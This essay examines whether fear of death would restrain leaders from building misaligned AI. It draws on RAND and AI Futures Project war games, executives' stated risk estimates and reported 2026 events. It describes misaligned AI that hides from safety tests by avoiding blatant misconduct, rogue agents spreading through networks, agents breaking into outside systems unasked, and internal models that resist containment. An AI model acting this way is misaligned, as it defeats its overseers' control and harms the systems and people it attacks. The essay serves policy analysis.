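RAND, an American research organisation, runs two-hour exercises in which participants act as senior officials advising the president during an AI crisis. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in one year, and its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. The exercises are meant to improve preparations for a crisis, not to predict what governments will do.

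The *Two Moonshots* scenario comes closest to testing whether officials would hold back. Participants learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed the AGI threshold and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought that whoever built AGI first would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

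So beliefs about how serious the danger was mattered in RAND's exercise, whereas uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference to the German students. The two results are compatible because every possible loss in the laboratory was large enough to justify buying the chips, while some of the people in RAND's exercise may have thought the danger from AI was too small to take priority over the danger from China. If so, self-interest would not have made them careful about AI.

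The script of the *Robot Insurgency* scenario includes misaligned AI. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and participants must respond without knowing who is behind it. A week later in the story, they learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents spreading through computer systems worldwide. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with 50 participants, including 17 current or former government officials. Most of the rest were researchers.

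Participants said that stopping a rogue AI from spreading would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. If China had launched the attack, however, they would treat it as an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. They thought they could not do both. This partly supports Geoffrey Hinton's claim that an AI takeover would unite rival governments, but those governments would first have to recognise that an AI was taking over. By then it might be too late, since many participants thought an AI that had spread so widely might be nearly impossible to stop.

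The players could not have prevented the rogue AI, so the exercise shows how officials might respond to a loss of control, not whether they would have avoided causing it. All the players also belonged to the same imaginary government, and nobody played a Chinese leader who could refuse to cooperate.

### The same fear in Washington and in Beijing

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and has continued to run them. A session can last more than six hours, and one player acts as the AI systems. In the versions described here, that player draws the AI's goals from a set that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. The other players don't know which goals were drawn.

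One participant has described two of these games, which differed mainly in who feared the AI. In the first, the American president was much more worried and more competent than the organisers expect a real president to be. The United States led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's leaders were worried and competent, but the other players behaved as they thought their real counterparts would, and the AI systems won easily.

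The difference was bargaining power. The United States had far more computing power, so China was happy to accept almost any pause that gave it a share of the eventual benefits. China had nothing comparable to offer an American leadership that was winning and didn't much mind the risk. It couldn't persuade even trading partners such as Brazil to support its proposals. American companies tested their AI but missed that it was misaligned, because they looked mainly for blatant misconduct, which the AI avoided.

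Two games are weak evidence, and other participants thought that China could have bargained harder from the start. Still, the result illustrates how little a frightened leader may achieve when their country is behind. Laboratory games usually leave this out by giving all players equal power. The organisers also decided in advance which leader would be afraid, so the two games can't show whether a real president would be.

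The self-interest argument did once hold surprisingly well for the AI side. In another tabletop game, all the AI systems were misaligned, and their players refused to build superintelligence because they doubted they could control it. The players may have reached this conclusion more easily than a real president would, since people who attend such games tend to know a lot about how AI can go wrong.

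### Small losses and imaginary power

Anyone who plays a game about AI disaster has already heard that one is possible. Some will be more careful as a result, and others may take risks to see what happens. The German students had no such cue, because Barrett and Dannenberg didn't tell them the game was about climate change.

Designers must also decide how likely misalignment is and how much safety work reduces it, though nobody knows the true figures. Their own views could influence those choices. The AI Futures Project, for example, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A designer who expected AI to be easy to control would probably have written different rules, though that doesn't mean the AI Futures Project rigged its games.

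The most obvious weakness of these games is that players don't risk their lives. Hurlstone's players went home with about $20 on average, half of it a fee for turning up, and someone who doesn't mind losing $18 might be terrified of dying. Games may therefore make people look more reckless than real leaders would be. But they also leave out the prizes that might tempt a real leader to take the risk, such as ruling the world or living for another thousand years.

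If each player in the chip game stood to lose €150 instead of €15, and chips cost the same, one more chip would be worth €1.55 to its buyer, even if the danger point could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Selfish players could then sustain cooperation despite the uncertainty under which every group in the experiment failed. Fear of death might likewise let AI leaders sustain cooperation, provided that they didn't also have much more to lose by holding back. A leader like Bostrom's, who hopes to gain centuries of life, would have much more to lose by holding back.

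## What today's AI leaders say and do about losing control

The people who run the leading AI companies have far more at stake than players in laboratory experiments. Some of them have said publicly how likely they think an AI disaster is, and they are building the technology anyway. Whether this refutes the self-interest argument, as it appears to, depends on why they are building it and what they do when caution means giving something up.

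### The odds they give

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all signed it. Roussel and colleagues cite these signatures in arguing that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg did not sign. Two months earlier, Musk had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before that letter appeared.

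| Leader | Age | Signed the 2023 statement | Stated chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 43 | Yes | 10 to 25% (2023), 25% (2025) |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 55 | No | 10 to 20% (2024), 20% (2025) |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 50 | Yes | "Non-zero" (2025) |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 41 | Yes | No figure |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 42 | No | No figure |

Amodei's estimate covers any catastrophe for civilization, including those caused by people misusing AI, whereas Musk was talking about annihilation. Both gave their numbers in interviews or on stage, so the gap between 20 and 25 percent means little. Altman has generally avoided percentages, but in January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Zuckerberg called doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" in 2017. By 2025 he accepted that superintelligence would raise new safety problems, but he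 seemed more worried about being late. That September he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the bigger risk.

Some of the frightening estimates may be advertising, as critics often claim, since saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. But advertising doesn't explain why Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

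If these leaders believe their own figures, they are accepting more risk than their ages would justify. Under Binder's rule, with safety improving by 10 percent a year, a patient and selfish leader without rivals would launch at a risk of about 2 percent at Altman's age and 7 percent at Musk's. Amodei and Musk have named figures several times higher. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody has launched a superintelligence yet, and a company can work on AI for years and still stop before the dangerous step. Still, the wish to avoid dying of old age can't by itself explain why people this young would hurry.

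### Why they say they build it

Some AI leaders talk about disease and death. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In a 2024 essay, he suggested that it might also double the human lifespan. Altman has invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to healthy life. Hassabis has said that AI might help cure all disease within a decade or so.

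So Bostrom's leader, who gambles for a longer life, has some basis in reality. But someone whose father died too early for a cure may well want to save other people's fathers, and none of the three describes the benefit as personal.

Rulers are interested in long life too. In September 2025, a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both then 72, discussing it. Putin's interpreter mentioned repeated organ transplants, and Xi replied that some people predict humans may live to 150 this century. This was small talk, and neither mentioned AI. Still, they evidently did not find the idea absurd, though Häggström expects most people to.

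The other common reason is that somebody else will build it. The best evidence for this is in private emails made public by Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. Two years later, Altman's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk of his fear that Hassabis might use AI to become a dictator, and added that they didn't want a structure in which Musk could become one either. Heads of rival companies can evidently feel more enmity (e) than their modest personal stake in losing would suggest.

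In public, they now usually name a foreign rival instead. Amodei writes that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Zuckerberg, in an August 2026 essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, favours "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Musk said in 2023 that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but would build his own because a pause seemed unrealistic.

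Musk has also given a reason that none of the models includes. Launching a new version of his company's AI in July 2025, he said he thought it would turn out well for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to it turning out badly because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". He may have been joking, or making the best of something he thought he couldn't prevent. Taken literally, the remark means he places some value on witnessing the event even if it kills him. That would raise the risk he is willing to accept, even if he has no hostility to humanity and no wish for AI to replace it.

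In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that he is gambling, and objects to people who picture AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the odds depend on how developers train, inspect and restrain their systems, and that good choices can make the risk very small. On this view, a careful company lowers the danger by taking part, because it shows that a precaution is workable and competition then spreads it. For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies usually become interested in the practice too.

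Some evidence supports Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's strategy of setting safety standards that competitors will follow. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy setting out which safeguards it would require at each level of AI capability, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. But Amodei concedes that his strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up everyone else.

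### Nine hours in September

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded early in September that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed "for much longer", according to *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026). A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

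On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also thought that a more capable group of agents, as misaligned as the one in OpenAI's incident, might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He wrote that every company should act as if that incident had happened to it. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" within an hour, Altman agreed that afternoon, and Hassabis said in the evening that the essay pointed in the right direction. The day before the essay came out, Altman had said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

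Amodei proposed much less than a pause. Companies would keep training new models but spend longer making them safe, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees would check their work. After that, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits, and governments would try to reach an agreement with China. He thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

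That is an optimistic view of safety research. If "greatly" means by half over two years, the risk falls by about 29 percent a year, nearly three times the rate in most of the examples so far. By Binder's rule, a selfish leader in their forties who believed this, had no rivals and faced a 25 percent risk would wait more than ten years, until the risk was below 1 percent.

Amodei asks for far less than that. He says democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches a very similar result, in which the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. To protect the lead that makes this caution possible, Amodei wants to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, while also seeking its cooperation on safety. Beijing is unlikely to see the chip controls as a safety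 measure.

There are less flattering explanations for the calls to slow down. Karpf (2026), *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead gains if the others agree to hold their positions. Berkowitz suggests that volunteering for restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, with elections then 51 days away and legislators demanding action. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their calls for a slowdown were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors.

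Musk's support doesn't fit Karpf's explanation very well, because xAI was behind. But a company that is behind also gains if the leading company slows down. Commercial interest can explain why almost any of these companies would endorse a slowdown, so the endorsements are weak evidence of what their leaders fear. Sacks's test is better because it is based on what they did next.

### Promises kept and promises loosened

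By late November they had done some of it. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei had promised. It had also delayed one recent model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, to improve security. OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Mills (2026) reports the last two steps in *Scoop*, citing the companies' own spokespeople. Neither company gave a figure for its step.

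Amodei's November essay goes further and outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested perplexity as a shared measure of how far each company's models have advanced, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

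A common measure would help companies see whether a rival had crossed an agreed line. It would not show them where the danger begins, and Barrett and Dannenberg's students cooperated only when they knew this almost exactly. An agreement on perplexity would therefore need penalties as well as measurements.

Anthropic had held back before. It had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI started one anyway when it released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. By waiting, Anthropic lost a chance to be first in an enormous market and delayed the race by a few months at most.

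Other promises have weakened under competition. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far for research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible for this research less than a year later, after both team leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

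Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. Its 2023 policy had committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The new version made any such delay depend partly on whether Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Seven months later, Anthropic asked those competitors to slow down together. The two positions are consistent, since someone who thinks stopping alone is useless has reason to want a joint agreement. But a company that just wanted to keep training more powerful models could also have taken both positions.

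Safety spending would be a useful check on what AI leaders say, but the leading companies don't publish full accounts of it. Amodei says Anthropic devotes a substantial fraction of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks, but he doesn't give a number.

The best-known outside grades come from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies were in the D range. No company scored above a D on preparation for extreme risks such as loss of control. The institute campaigns for a moratorium, so one would expect strict grades, but a panel of outside experts does the grading. The grades predate the events of 2026.

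The Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft had taken a different approach, drafting a code of conduct for its own AI models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model would have to accept being shut down, and would have to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

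Microsoft would have a commercial reason to build controllable AI even if nobody there feared extinction. Its customers are mostly businesses, which have obvious reasons to prefer software that stops when told to. That commercial reason holds at least until a customer has to choose between an obedient model and a noticeably more capable one.

### Models their own makers doubt

In November 2026, Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. The models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think this is fixable, and others think the companies should stop training new models. Researchers with direct knowledge of the models said they feared that executives would choose profits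 over safety, and several employees thought their executives no longer understood how serious the danger was.

The two companies employ thousands of people, and those who speak to reporters about this are probably more worried than their colleagues. But if these sources are right about their bosses, the self-interest argument relies on a fear that is strongest among people who can't make the decision.

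One proposal under discussion is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and sell only what they produce. This would protect the public from criminals who might misuse a model, and the company from blame for the misuse. It would do much less about a model that tries to escape, since it could start from the company's own computers. Anthropic's spokesperson likewise told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly.

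Meanwhile, both companies have kept using their unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an OpenAI model has helped to solve hundreds of other problems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January 2026 essay in which Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization would find it very hard to restrain. He was thinking of money, but researchers may find results like the Riemann proof at least as hard to give up.

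### Washington after the call for a slowdown

Donald Trump reacted to the September appeals with contempt. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that America had one. It was the third time in three days that he had pushed back (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He also called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and said that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies (The New Daily, 2026, *Trump*).

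Trump is 80, an age at which about 6 percent of American men die each year. By Binder's rule, a selfish leader with that death rate would accept a risk of about 38 percent. But Trump has said nothing to suggest that he has weighed a large risk and decided to take it. If he means what he writes, he thinks the risk is small. As a candidate in February 2024, though, he told Fox Business that AI was maybe the most dangerous thing out there. He may have changed his mind, or he may now be saying what suits a president who wants to beat China and keep the stock market up.

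His government's record is similarly mixed. In January 2025 he revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. His AI Action Plan that July was mainly about winning a race, but it also called for research into controlling AI and understanding how it works. On 29 September 2026, two weeks after the remark about a smart president, he signed an accord on "super intelligence" with six technology companies. It commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

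The accord is voluntary, though the White House has considered giving it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Zuckerberg, standing with the president, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Companies have good reason to want that confidence, but people can also have it in a system that doesn't work as intended.

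### Beijing and London

Lower-ranking Chinese officials had raised similar concerns before Xi said in Shanghai that AI must stay under human control. Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can step on the accelerator with confidence if the brakes don't work. That September, Chinese regulators and standards bodies issued a new version of their AI safety framework, which discusses the possibility of AI escaping human control.

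The framework is only guidance, however, while China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, are mostly about what AI systems may say. Companies must register their models and keep politically unacceptable content out of the answers. The Communist Party has so far used binding rules more against subversive speech than against the risk of AI takeover, which suggests that it sees subversive speech as the more immediate threat to its rule.

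If the party did become frightened, it could act quickly. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market launch, which would have been the largest in history, days before it was due. No American president could easily do the same to OpenAI. But in September Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was similarly reconsidering the speed of AI development. In autumn 2025 Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology companies, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Rendall and colleagues still doubt that the Chinese state is racing, and one company's plan doesn't prove otherwise, since talk of superintelligence also attracts investors in China.

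The US and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi announced a further dialogue in September 2026. These agreements are modest, and all of them leave both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has gone further in his public statements. On 30 November 2026 his office quoted him calling for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants to use the role to win support for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. He has indicated that international principles should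 come before a British law on AI.

Burnham's position requires little sacrifice from Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and no British-owned company is close to building superintelligence. Limits on the leaders would keep Britain from falling further behind and protect it from an American or Chinese mistake. Burnham's fear may be real, but a purely selfish British government would take the same position. A harder test would be whether he would support a limit that drove DeepMind's jobs out of London.

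### Guessing at motives

Almost all of these decisions have several possible explanations. The leader may be afraid of dying or worried about other people. Lawyers may have warned about lawsuits, the company may want a better reputation, or the delay may have suited its business. Leaders also have mixed motives and may not know which one mattered most.

Some kinds of restraint are more revealing than others, because the motives recommend different things.

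| Motive | Keep a dangerous model from the public | Limit its use inside the company | Bear costs that outsiders won't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear for oneself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concern for others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoiding lawsuits | Yes | Only if outsiders could be hurt | Only if it might come out in court |
| Reputation | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Commercial timing | If the model isn't ready to sell | No | Only if it pays off later |

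Keeping a model from the public is therefore very weak evidence that its makers fear it, while restricting what it may do on the company's own computers is stronger evidence. Outsiders rarely see such internal restrictions, which is one practical argument for embedded evaluators.

Lawsuits do change behaviour. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. But the law is a poor substitute for leaders' own fear of losing control of AI. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even after a lesser disaster, a court couldn't take more from a company than it owns. Shareholders would therefore lose no more from a disaster that killed a billion people than from one that only bankrupted the company.

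Anthropic's delay of Claude in 2022 is harder to explain as commercial self-interest. The company gave up a commercial lead, and the delay did little for its reputation because few outsiders knew about it at the time. Fear or conscience seems the best explanation, though a small company may also have doubted that it was ready to serve millions of users. The motive for the recent delay to pre-training is less clear, because better security protects valuable models from competitors as well as keeping dangerous ones from criminals.

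Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 is even more ambiguous. It gave up, or at least postponed, a great deal of money. But Anthropic was beating OpenAI at the time, so it was a bad moment to invite investors to compare the two. Anthropic did go public that autumn, and Amodei repeated then that AI was developing too fast. A private company doesn't have public shareholders who might resent a costly delay, so on this point OpenAI's conduct fits the call for caution better than Anthropic's.

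The table doesn't separate fear for oneself from concern for others, because extinction would harm everyone equally. Telling them apart would require looking at dangers that a leader could escape. Altman evidently thinks about his own survival. In 2016 he told the *New Yorker* that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in Big Sur that he could fly to. In 2023 he said that none of these preparations would help if advanced AI went wrong. He seems to accept the first premise of the self-interest argument, that the failure would reach him, but he has continued to build AI.

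### Building despite the danger

At least some of these leaders seem to believe that AI could kill them, yet they continue to build it. This refutes the simplest form of the argument, that any leader who sees the danger will refuse to build such AI. It doesn't show that they are indifferent to the danger, because a leader who quit would not necessarily avoid all of the risk they describe.

Suppose the head of a company believes that the chance of disaster is 25 percent if the company carries on and 20 percent if it closes, because its rivals would continue. Quitting would make this person only 5 percentage points safer. If a disaster is worth nothing to them, they should carry on when

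0.75 × (value of life as one of the winners) > 0.80 × (value of life as a bystander)

When rivals would keep building AI, a selfish leader gains by continuing if life as one of the winners would be only about 7 percent better. Without rivals, closing the company would remove the whole risk, so success would have to make life a third better than it is now to justify continuing. A leader who agrees with Amodei that a careful company lowers the total risk has a selfish reason to stay even without such a reward, since leaving would make them less safe.

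Five companies could all reason this way about a danger they jointly create. If each adds 5 percentage points to a total risk of 25 percent, none can remove more than a fifth of it by stopping. It therefore matters whether they would accept a joint agreement. Hassabis was asked in Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so. Amodei considers a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, because of the benefits of AI and because he thinks it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

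It is hard to hold Amodei to that promise. He hasn't said what chance of disaster he would consider unsafe. Evidently the 25 percent chance he gave in 2025 wasn't high enough, although that figure includes other companies' AI and human misuse. He also hasn't said who would decide. If his staff now doubt that the strongest models can be controlled, the decision may depend on whether he believes them.

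To clearly refute the idea that self-interest would stop any leader from building misaligned AI, we would need a leader who was far ahead, knew the danger, could count on everyone else to hold back, and kept building anyway. None of the company heads has been in that position. Trump and Xi come closest, because together they could impose limits on nearly all the companies that matter, but Trump has dismissed the danger and Xi has not explained what he means by it.
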